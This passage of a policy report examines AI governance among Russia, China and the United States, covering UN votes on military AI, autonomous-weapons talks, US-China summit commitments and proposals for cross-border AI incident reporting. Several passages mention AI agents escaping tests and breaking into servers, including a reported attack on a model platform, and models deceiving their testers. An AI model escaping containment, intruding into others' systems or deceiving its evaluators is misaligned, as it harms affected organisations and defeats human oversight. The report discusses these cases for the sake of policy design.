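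China followed with the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. Most of its 13 points concern the spread of AI, including computing infrastructure, data and open-source development. One point covers safety and recommends that countries test for risks, share threat information and develop emergency responses. Premier Li Qiang, who presented the plan in Shanghai, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly headquartered there. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. In July 2026 he called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes.

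A new organisation in Shanghai would fit awkwardly with China's insistence that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. Chinese officials say the organisation would support the UN's work, and it could if it concentrated on training and access to technology, which many poorer countries want and the UN has little money to provide. But China, as host, would have much influence over the agenda, and the proposal stresses development more than safety.

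Russia has mostly supported Chinese initiatives on civilian AI. In May 2024 Putin and Xi issued a joint statement, which their ambassadors submitted to the UN (2024). In it, Russia welcomed China's AI initiative, and the two governments agreed to consult regularly on AI and to coordinate their positions on its regulation in international bodies.

The July 2025 BRICS statement on AI shows how much of this programme other large countries will accept. The leaders of BRICS, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, said the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. They defended each country's digital sovereignty and right to development, and asked for fairer access to the technology. The tone is mild, probably because India and Brazil do not want to join a bloc against Washington.

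### The UN panel and Russia's draft

Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations spoke about AI in the general debate of September 2026, up from five in 2022. More delegations raised AI than climate change.

The UN's two new AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, originated in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, which was part of the Pact for the Future. Russia objected to the pact and proposed an amendment stating that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment, and China abstained. The amendment revived the non-interference clause of 2009, but this time Russia did not have China's vote.

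Russia later supported the two bodies, at least in public. The Assembly created them without a vote in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with Russia and China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation argued that the UN was exceeding its competence. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva that July.

Russia and China voted for the UN panel, but their votes do not commit them to its findings. The panel has since warned about loss of control, an argument that barely appears in Russian doctrine. The two governments' votes lent authority to that warning, and would make it somewhat awkward for them to dismiss the panel's next one as Western alarmism.

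In November 2026 Russia brought its own draft on AI to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial matters. The draft supports the panel and the Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Kommersant reports that it leaves out military uses and requires respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, told reporters that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future without the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations. Vesti reports that the drafters also stress that AI must not become a monopoly of chosen states or companies. This restates the 2009 clause on dominance in terms of development.

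The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports the objections. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that Russia had departed from an earlier commitment and was trying to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

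None of these objections concerned censorship, which had been the main complaint about the earlier texts. Some opponents may simply have been unwilling to give Russia a diplomatic success while it was fighting in Ukraine. But developing countries did not all support the draft either. Zambia, which co-leads a UN group on AI capacity-building with China, abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue. Kommersant lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. China is not on the list, although the draft repeats much of what Chinese diplomats say about AI.

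A resolution that passes narrowly can still lead to a treaty. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution to begin work on a cybercrime treaty by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Western governments had opposed the idea but joined the talks to limit the damage. Five years later the Assembly adopted the finished convention without a vote. The AI draft is much less ambitious because it would not start treaty negotiations. The full Assembly is due to vote on it in December 2026.

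### How the three countries vote on military AI

A draft resolution goes first to one of the Assembly's committees, where every member state can vote, and then to the full Assembly. Resolutions are not binding, but the votes show what positions governments are willing to take publicly. The table covers the main votes since 2024 and the 2023 vote, the first on autonomous weapons. "Not against" means that a country did not vote against the text.

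| Subject and date | Result | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | 164 to 5, 8 abstaining | Against | Abstained | For |
| Civilian AI, 2024: one American and one Chinese text | No vote | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Military AI, 2024 (committee) | 165 to 2, 6 abstaining | Against | For | For |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 (committee) | 161 to 3, 13 abstaining | Against | Not against | For |
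| Military AI, 2025 (Assembly) | 167 to 5 | Against | Not against | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 (Assembly) | 118 to 9, 44 abstaining | Against | Not against | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 (committee) | 156 to 5, 8 abstaining | Against | Not against | Against |
| Members of the UN panel, 2026 (Assembly) | 117 to 2, 2 abstaining | For | For | Against |
| Russia's draft on AI governance, 2026 (committee) | 79 to 57, 47 abstaining | For | Not a co-sponsor | Against |

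The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI was cautious. It encouraged states to discuss risks such as an arms race, miscalculation and the spread of military AI to armed groups, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The final text, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI systems. Only Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution in committee.

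Russia explains such votes by saying that the talks belong in Geneva, where a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, and that existing law already covers the new weapons. Its argument against duplicating the talks is reasonable, since small countries struggle to send experts to several sets of them. But the Geneva group decides by consensus, so Russia can block any decision there, while in the General Assembly it can be outvoted.

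The United States supported the 2024 text but opposed the 2025 one, after Donald Trump had returned to office. His administration said it rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes American and Russian opposition to that year's resolutions on military AI and nuclear command. The United States objects because it does not want the UN to govern AI at all, whereas Russia is content for the UN to discuss civilian AI. On military AI, Russia's votes are now closer to those of the United States than to China's.

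The nuclear resolution is the strangest case. It demands human control and oversight of "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", according to the UN's record of the vote. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it, even though the three Western governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Putin says much the same about final decisions in general. One difference is that the resolution covers whole systems, including the sensors and software that supply a warning, while the Western promise covered only the actions critical to a launch. Governments also dislike letting the UN General Assembly tell them how to run their nuclear forces. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not vote against the text.

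Russia and China disagreed in July 2023, when the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI. China's ambassador called for a stop button, but Russia's representative questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all and said experts might need several years to work through the subject.

China's support for rules on military AI has limits too. In 2023 it endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI at a conference in The Hague, to which the organisers had not invited Russia. A year later in Seoul, it declined to endorse a more detailed document. China seems more comfortable with general principles than with texts that describe what an army should do.

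### Autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty under which states have restricted weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Supporters of new rules want to add a protocol on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The first General Assembly resolution on these weapons asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. Russia and India were among the five states that opposed it, as CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reports, and China abstained. In October 2026 another resolution won 163 votes, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, published by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban.

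The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda at the start in a dispute over observers' rights. Russia had held up a meeting of the expert group in a similar way in March 2022. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In the same week, Putin, Xi and Trump issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen.

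The UN talks on "killer robots" ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue for another two years. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says that Russia, the United States and Israel had opposed binding rules. The final text leaves open whether any future measures will be binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report in Arab News, attributes the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition. One diplomat told Reuters that a protocol was at least still possible.

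Russia has some respectable arguments against a protocol on autonomous weapons. The law of war already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether a person or a machine carries them out. States have not agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and a protocol without Russia, the United States and Israel would mostly bind countries that do not make such weapons. But existing law does not specify how much control a commander must keep over a drone after launch, which a protocol would have to settle. Russia also has a direct interest in the answer, because its V2U drones appear to find their own targets in Ukraine, and a rule requiring a working link to an operator would probably make them illegal.

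China's position is less clear. In a 2018 paper, it proposed that states restrict weapons that are lethal, act without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, do not discriminate between targets, and learn from their surroundings in ways that may exceed human expectations. China has since said it would support a binding agreement when conditions are ripe.

Two of these characteristics, that nobody can stop the weapon and that its learning may exceed human expectations, come unusually close to describing loss of control. But if a weapon must have all five, the definition covers almost nothing an army would want to buy, because armies have little use for a weapon that nobody can stop and that hits targets at random. The V2U apparently cannot be recalled, but there is no evidence that it learns in combat, so Russia could keep using it under such a ban, as could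 China if it built something similar. A definition this narrow lets a government support a ban while giving up very little.

### What each gains from the other

Russia gets more out of the partnership on AI than China does. It has no frontier models, so its views on how to govern them carry little weight alone. They carry more when Chinese diplomats also speak of sovereignty, non-interference and technological monopoly, because China has some of the world's best models and much technology to offer. Chinese technology has also helped Russia cope with Western restrictions. Bendett and Kania (2019), in *A new Sino-Russian high-tech partnership*, found that Russia did not appear to share American concerns about the security of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. They also saw the two governments promoting cyber sovereignty together in other countries and in international bodies.

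China benefits from having another permanent member of the Security Council, Russia, agree with it on sovereignty and American export controls. It may also benefit when Russia blocks an agreement that would have constrained both countries' armies. Russia took most of the blame for the result in Geneva, and Reuters did not name China among the opponents of binding rules. As long as Russia objects, Chinese diplomats do not have to show how strict a protocol they would accept, though none of this proves that China wanted the talks to fail.

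The partnership also has a drawback for China, which wants other countries to see it as a responsible AI power. Sponsoring texts alongside Russia, Belarus and North Korea would make that harder. China's own 2024 resolution won American support and passed without a vote, while a Russian draft that addressed some of the same issues two years later split the committee.

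## What have China and the United States agreed, and where does that leave Russia?

China and the United States have agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They made these promises between 2024 and 2026 in summit statements and officials' remarks, which are not legally binding. Russia is not part of any of these agreements. In November 2026, all three countries promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in a joint declaration, but it does not mention AI.

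### Geneva and Lima in 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The White House said afterwards that its delegation had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office in January 2025.

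The two presidents went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account included the same commitment, and both governments called for caution in developing military AI. The nuclear commitment is still the clearest the two countries have made to each other on AI, because it covers a specific decision and both governments published it.

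The promise of human control was also easy to make, since neither country is known to have considered letting a machine decide on a nuclear strike. It covers only the final decision, so a president who ordered a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles would still be keeping it.

### A dialogue within the trade talks

Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that in January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in Davos for the official talks to resume. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Just before Trump visited Beijing in May, the official newspaper People's Daily listed AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge China and the United States share.

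The Beijing summit produced very little text on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answering a reporter's question on 19 May, confirmed that the presidents had agreed "to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue". The report gives no date or agenda for the dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* treats the promise of the summit's new channels as uncertain.

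Each side suspected the other's motives. Asia Times predicted that the autumn summit would focus on the risks of frontier AI and on intellectual property, an agenda that suits American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models. It also reported that Chinese state media commonly portrayed Washington as wanting talks because it feared losing the AI race. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries.

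By September the heads of several American AI companies were calling for stricter regulation. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and media dismissed the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering" to help the United States. These accusations show how easily either government could present a safety proposal as a trick by the other.

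The first talks took place in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, but diplomats and security officials ran that meeting. This time AI was one subject in a round of trade talks that also covered tariffs and investment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handled the proposed incident channel for the American side.

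Putting AI into the trade talks has some advantages, because those negotiators meet often (the September round was their eighth) and have direct access to their presidents. But the Geneva talks had already shown that China connects AI safety with export controls, and trade officials are the most likely to bargain over the two together. A tariff dispute could also delay unrelated discussions about runaway agents. Treasury officials are not an obvious choice for judging whether a model has deceived its testers, so both governments would have to bring in technical staff.

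### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and held talks with Trump on the 24th. According to the Chinese summary, as reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi said the two countries could continue the AI dialogue and jointly prevent "misuse and abuse" of AI. He also repeated his demand for human control, but the joint action he offered was against misuse.

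The White House published the results late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version the next day. The table gives the wording of both versions as ChinaTechNews quotes it.

| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
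| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The texts are so similar that the two governments must have negotiated them together. The main difference is the name of the technology. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The State Council's text does not use the term.

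The name could matter if officials ever have to apply the text. In Chinese, as in English, "super intelligence" (*chaoji zhineng*) suggests a machine that surpasses people. A Chinese official could argue that an "SI incident" must involve such a machine, which would exclude nearly every AI failure so far. The State Council's term, "AI incidents", avoids that argument, and a future joint text would do better to use it or to define the American term.

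The difference over dates is smaller. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel and what the two sides would tell each other. In the September texts, the two sides agree only that there should be a channel and leave open how it would work. Some commentators compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but the 1963 memorandum that set up that line between Washington and Moscow also specified the equipment, the cable routes and the languages.

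The two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications. Analysts cited by CBS News seem right that the summit brought no major breakthrough but set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place, and the English-language press does not seem to have reported one by early December. The two governments may have met quietly, or treated the presidents' meeting that month as sufficient, but the Chinese account of that meeting does not describe it as a round of the dialogue. If the round was late, the delay would be short by diplomatic standards, but it would be the first commitment under the agreement that the two sides had missed.

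### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. American officials described an agreement on AI that does not appear in the Chinese account.

Bessent gave the most specific version the next day on CNBC. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later said that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The quotations come from a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

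These are at least two different promises. If an officer launches a hundred drones and leaves them to choose their own targets, the operation meets Bessent's last version, because a human was involved in launching it. It would break his first version, which covers "any" military decision, because the drones then make many decisions by themselves. The last version is narrower and would hardly restrict the weapons that armies are buying now. Even Russia's V2U drones would comply with it, since a person launches them.

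"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which both governments used in Lima. An officer who approves each of a machine's recommendations within seconds is involved, but may not be in control. The Shenzhen promise covers far more weapons than the Lima one but requires less of the people in charge of them. It is also unclear whether anyone could check that the promise was being kept.

Trump was vaguer, saying he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). At a White House press conference on 20 November, he went further and said they had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together. The Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported that remark, so the wording here is a translation.

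The official Chinese account is more modest. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. This was Xi's proposal, and Xinhua does not report Trump's answer. The account mentions neither military decisions nor joint rules. The longer Chinese text on the CAC's website adds that Trump wanted more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Its translators kept the American term when reporting Trump's words and used the usual Chinese word for AI when reporting Xi's.

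In both the English and the Chinese text, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The phrase dates from the Beijing summit in May, when the White House also used it in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). It also covers trade, drugs, migration and Taiwan, so it has little to do with strategic stability in the nuclear sense. The action plan would be a natural place for the AI dialogue and the incident channel, but the accounts do not give its contents.

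Bessent's account of the agreement may be accurate even though the Chinese side has been silent about it. China's defence ministry said in March that weapon systems must stay under human control, so Xi could have accepted Bessent's wording without changing Chinese policy. Summit accounts are selective, and Chinese officials may have preferred Xi's general phrase to a specific military promise. But a promise that only one side has announced is hard to invoke later. If Washington accused China of using AI in a way that broke the promise, Beijing could answer that it had never published the commitment.

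Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The simplest way to strengthen it would be for both governments to publish the same sentence, as they did in 2024.

### Chip controls and the rejection of global rules

On the day he met Xi, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, EconoTimes reports. He also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. The next day he spoke of safety rules agreed with Xi.

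The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Trump's administration objects to rules made by international bodies, as its votes at the UN showed. A deal with Xi has no secretariat or court, and either president can drop it. But that also makes the deal depend heavily on the two presidents' relationship. Trump's party had just lost control of Congress, and the Democrats' leader in the Senate called the three-way summit "a historic embarrassment".

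Export controls work more strongly against cooperation. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. Earlier rules had mostly covered chips sold to China, so a Chinese company could still rent time on Nvidia chips in a data centre in another country, send its data there and receive a trained model back. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

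The rule could do serious damage. According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times, the Chinese developer Moonshot expected that losing this access entirely would double the gap between its major releases, to a year or more. Officials in Beijing will probably see the rule as a threat to national security, as they did the earlier chip controls.

Bessent told CNBC that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Washington is therefore asking China to cooperate on safety while describing American superiority as a safety measure. Chinese officials similarly treat China's technological development as a condition of security.

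The evidence so far slightly favours Bessent. Xi knew about the rule when he met Trump, and he still called for coordination on AI safety and agreed to the action plan. China has not publicly made the end of chip controls a condition for talking. But China gives up little by talking, and a better test would be to request something it is less willing to give, such as details of a Chinese model's failures. Some Chinese officials might also see the controls as useful. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because they are trying to build their own.

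Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. Reuters expects the meeting to deal with tariff cuts and the tariff truce. The leaders could also confirm the wording on military AI or announce a date for the next round of talks. If they do neither, trade issues will probably have displaced AI, which was a risk of putting AI on the trade agenda from the start.

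### Russia outside the channel

Putin was in Shenzhen too. After their separate meetings, the three presidents issued the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which Xinhua published in full. It makes four points and does not mention AI. In the first three, the countries promise to reform the UN, produce more refined fuel, and stop the International Criminal Court and similar bodies from abusing their jurisdiction. In the fourth, they reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say they will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

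The presidents set no date for the dialogue. According to Reuters, Putin said afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on it. The five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use.

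The September texts describe the AI dialogue and the channel as bilateral and do not provide for anyone else to join. In May, Guo justified the talks by calling China and the United States the "two leading AI powers", a description that excludes Russia. Russia's own talks with the Americans in China seem to have focused on other issues. EconoTimes reports that the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov called Ukraine arguably the main focus of Trump's meeting with Putin.

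China and the United States lose very little by leaving Russia out of work on frontier AI. The incidents that worry safety researchers most have come from the most capable models, which Russian companies do not make. A third party would also slow the talks, and many in Washington would object to sharing sensitive information with Moscow during the war in Ukraine.

An incident could still affect Russia. For example, American AI agents could escape from a test and break into a Russian bank. This is plausible because OpenAI's agents attacked a platform on which Russian companies publish models. Under the September agreement, Washington would have a channel for explaining the event to Beijing but not to Moscow. Russian doctrine attributes most attacks on the country's networks to hostile states, so Russian officials might well assume that the American government had ordered the break-in. An explanation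 that came first from the press or OpenAI would do little to reassure them.

A 2013 agreement between Russia and the United States might help. It provided for a direct telephone line and other contacts for serious computer incidents, and a break-in by AI agents would fit that purpose. Those contacts may not work well after years of sanctions and war, but reviving them would be easier than admitting Russia to the Chinese-US channel.

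Russia could also learn about incidents from China, since Putin and Xi agreed in 2024 that their governments would consult regularly on AI. But American officials would probably tell Beijing less if they expected everything they said to reach Moscow. China would then have to choose between keeping Russia informed and making its channel with the United States useful.

Russia also stands to lose political influence. It has long sought its rules for the information sphere at the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council. China is its main partner in UN debates on these rules, but if China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, settle matters between themselves, Russia will have much less say.

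### Whether the nuclear dialogue could take up AI

The three-way dialogue on nuclear risks is the only new forum that includes Russia, and "reducing nuclear risks" is broad enough to cover AI in warning and command systems. The three governments' public positions are also close. China and the United States made the Lima commitment in 2024, and Putin said at Valdai in October 2026 that a person must always make the final decision, though he was speaking about AI in general. The obvious first step would be for all three to affirm the Lima commitment in a joint statement.

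AI might suit China better than the usual subjects of nuclear diplomacy. Beijing has consistently refused three-way talks on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. A promise about who decides to launch does not limit the number of warheads, so China could accept it without giving up that position. For Washington and Moscow, it would fill a small part of the gap left by New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026.

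Russia might be the most reluctant to join a promise of human control over nuclear weapons. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which was designed to pass on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the country's leadership. Outsiders do not know how much of it is automatic, and a joint promise would raise questions about it that the Russian military has never wanted to answer. The United States also has secrets about its nuclear command, and both it and Russia voted against the UN's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command.

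Those votes are not conclusive, because a government may reject a rule in the General Assembly and accept nearly the same one in private talks with its rivals. The United States opposed the UN text in 2025 and, if Bessent is right, agreed to something broader with China a year later. Russia has argued that the General Assembly is the wrong place to discuss military AI, but that objection would not apply to a meeting of three nuclear powers.

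Even a successful nuclear dialogue would address only part of the problem. Its participants would be experts in missiles and radar and would have no reason to discuss a commercial AI agent that breaks into a software platform. Russia would still depend on what others chose to tell it about that kind of incident.

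## Could rival states report AI incidents to one another?

Rival states have warned each other about dangerous accidents before. They could probably do the same for AI if each warning were short and covered only events that crossed a border. They are much less likely to share full accounts of what goes wrong inside their laboratories. The channel that China and the United States agreed on in September 2026 could develop into either kind of exchange, because neither government has published rules for it.

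### What counts as an incident

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and is found on a server in Shanghai. The two governments would need rules on whether this counts as an incident, whether the company or the government reports it, how soon, and in how much detail. They would also need a rule on what Beijing may do with the report, such as whether it may publish the warning or ban the company's products.

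According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the United States and China to alert each other swiftly to serious incidents involving their AI models, but no public document names the staff or explains what should follow an alert. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of it. Stan (2026) says in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the proposal covers incidents that count as national security threats.

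Even with a threshold that seems this strict, the states would disagree about which incidents to report because they frame the dangers of AI differently. Chinese doctrine puts political security first, so a foreign chatbot that spread rumours about the Party's leaders would easily qualify. Russian officials could argue the same about a model that undermined traditional values, since their 2009 agreement with China lists harmful content as a threat. American officials would probably regard most such cases as speech and count only break-ins, sabotage and help with weapons. A safety researcher would also include a model that deceived its testers, even if it did no damage and never left the lab.

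If the definition included content, both sides could use the channel to complain about each other's propaganda, and duty officers would soon stop treating its messages as urgent. China and Russia would lose little by leaving content out, because they can already block a service and protest through their embassies.

Older agreements avoided this kind of dispute because they defined an incident by its possible effects. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention on nuclear accidents that could send significant radiation into another country. China, Russia and the United States all belong to it.

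A similar definition for AI might cover any AI system that enters or disrupts computers in another country, or seems likely to, without its government's authorisation. The two sides would not have to agree on whether the cause was a misaligned goal, a careless company or a criminal. The definition would exclude a deceptive model that stayed inside its developer's systems. That would be a loss for safety research, but governments are unlikely to report such cases to a rival anyway.

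### How earlier channels fared

The Moscow-Washington hotline replaced much slower communication in 1963. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) reports that during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet ambassador had to send his messages by telegraph runner. Leaders used the hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. One message from 1967 resembles what an AI channel would carry. After Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, passed this on to Egypt.

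The American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers were set up under a 1987 agreement. They exchange short messages in fixed formats around the clock, mostly about arms control. A 2013 agreement on computer incidents allowed the two governments to use this link for cyber questions too. It also provided for a direct telephone line, exchanges between their computer emergency teams, and a working group.

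These cyber measures worked poorly. The United States suspended the working group after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In October 2016, the Obama administration used the nuclear centres' link to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russian officials denied interfering, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov later said the United States had refused a Russian offer to publish the messages. In April 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, an official of Russia's Security Council said the United States had closed its channel for cyber talks.

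The routine missile notices lasted longer. In November 2024 Russia used the nuclear centres to tell the United States that it was about to fire a new missile at Ukraine, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving the message. A warning that prevents a misunderstanding is useful to both sides even when they are close to war, while an accusation of election interference gives the receiver no reason to cooperate.

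China and the United States have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their militaries since 2008. Ruhl cites reports that American officials used the military hotline in 2020 to reassure Chinese commanders who feared an attack. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister would not take a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

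The Reuters report *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response. This may take days. The delay is a serious problem for a telephone call, which needs someone with authority to answer, but a smaller one for a written notice. A duty office in Beijing could receive the notice and warn the owners of the affected computers before the leaders had agreed on a response. Sending a notice from Beijing would be harder, unless the leaders had approved the form and the threshold for sending one in advance.

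The UN's directory of contact points, launched in 2024, is the only one of these arrangements open to every member state. More than 110 states had named contacts by 2025, and the UN regularly tests whether they respond. Russia was one of the directory's main promoters. The directory lets states know whom to call, but it is voluntary, and a contact may acknowledge a message without providing useful information.

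The Chernobyl convention relies on governments to report their own accidents, and an AI agreement would have the same weakness. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. No government had reported an accident, and Russia denied that its plants were the source. Other countries could at least detect the radiation, but they might mistake an AI agent's activity on their servers for ordinary hacking.

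### Who would find out first

A government can report only the incidents it knows about. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026), a scientist at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that the nuclear centres carry notices about the governments' own weapons, while private companies run the most advanced AI. Some of the break-ins of 2026 became public only because the companies reported them, in some cases months later. Al-Sayed concludes that a reporting channel would be pointless without regulation of those companies.

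The table compares the domestic rules most likely to supply a channel with information.

| Rules | What must be reported | How fast | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, cybersecurity incident measures (2025) | Serious attacks, faults and data leaks, and hacked official or news sites that spread banned content | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Sector regulators, police or the CAC |
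| Russia, critical infrastructure law (2017) and FSB order (2019) | Failures or security breaches in critical computer systems, whatever the cause | 3 hours for the most important systems, 24 hours for others | A national centre set up by the FSB |
| EU, AI Act and its code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or rights, disrupted infrastructure and, under the code, serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office |
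| California, SB 53 (2025) | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen models, and some deception of developers by models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State emergency office, or another suitable authority if lives are in danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | Safety incidents with advanced models | 72 hours | State authorities |

Chinese and Russian reporting duties fall mainly on the organisation whose network has failed or been attacked, while European and American ones fall on the company that built the AI. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would learn of the intrusion within hours but might not learn that an AI agent was responsible. The developer might know that, but its report could reach California officials two weeks later. California's law allows them to pass such reports to the federal government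 but does not require them to.

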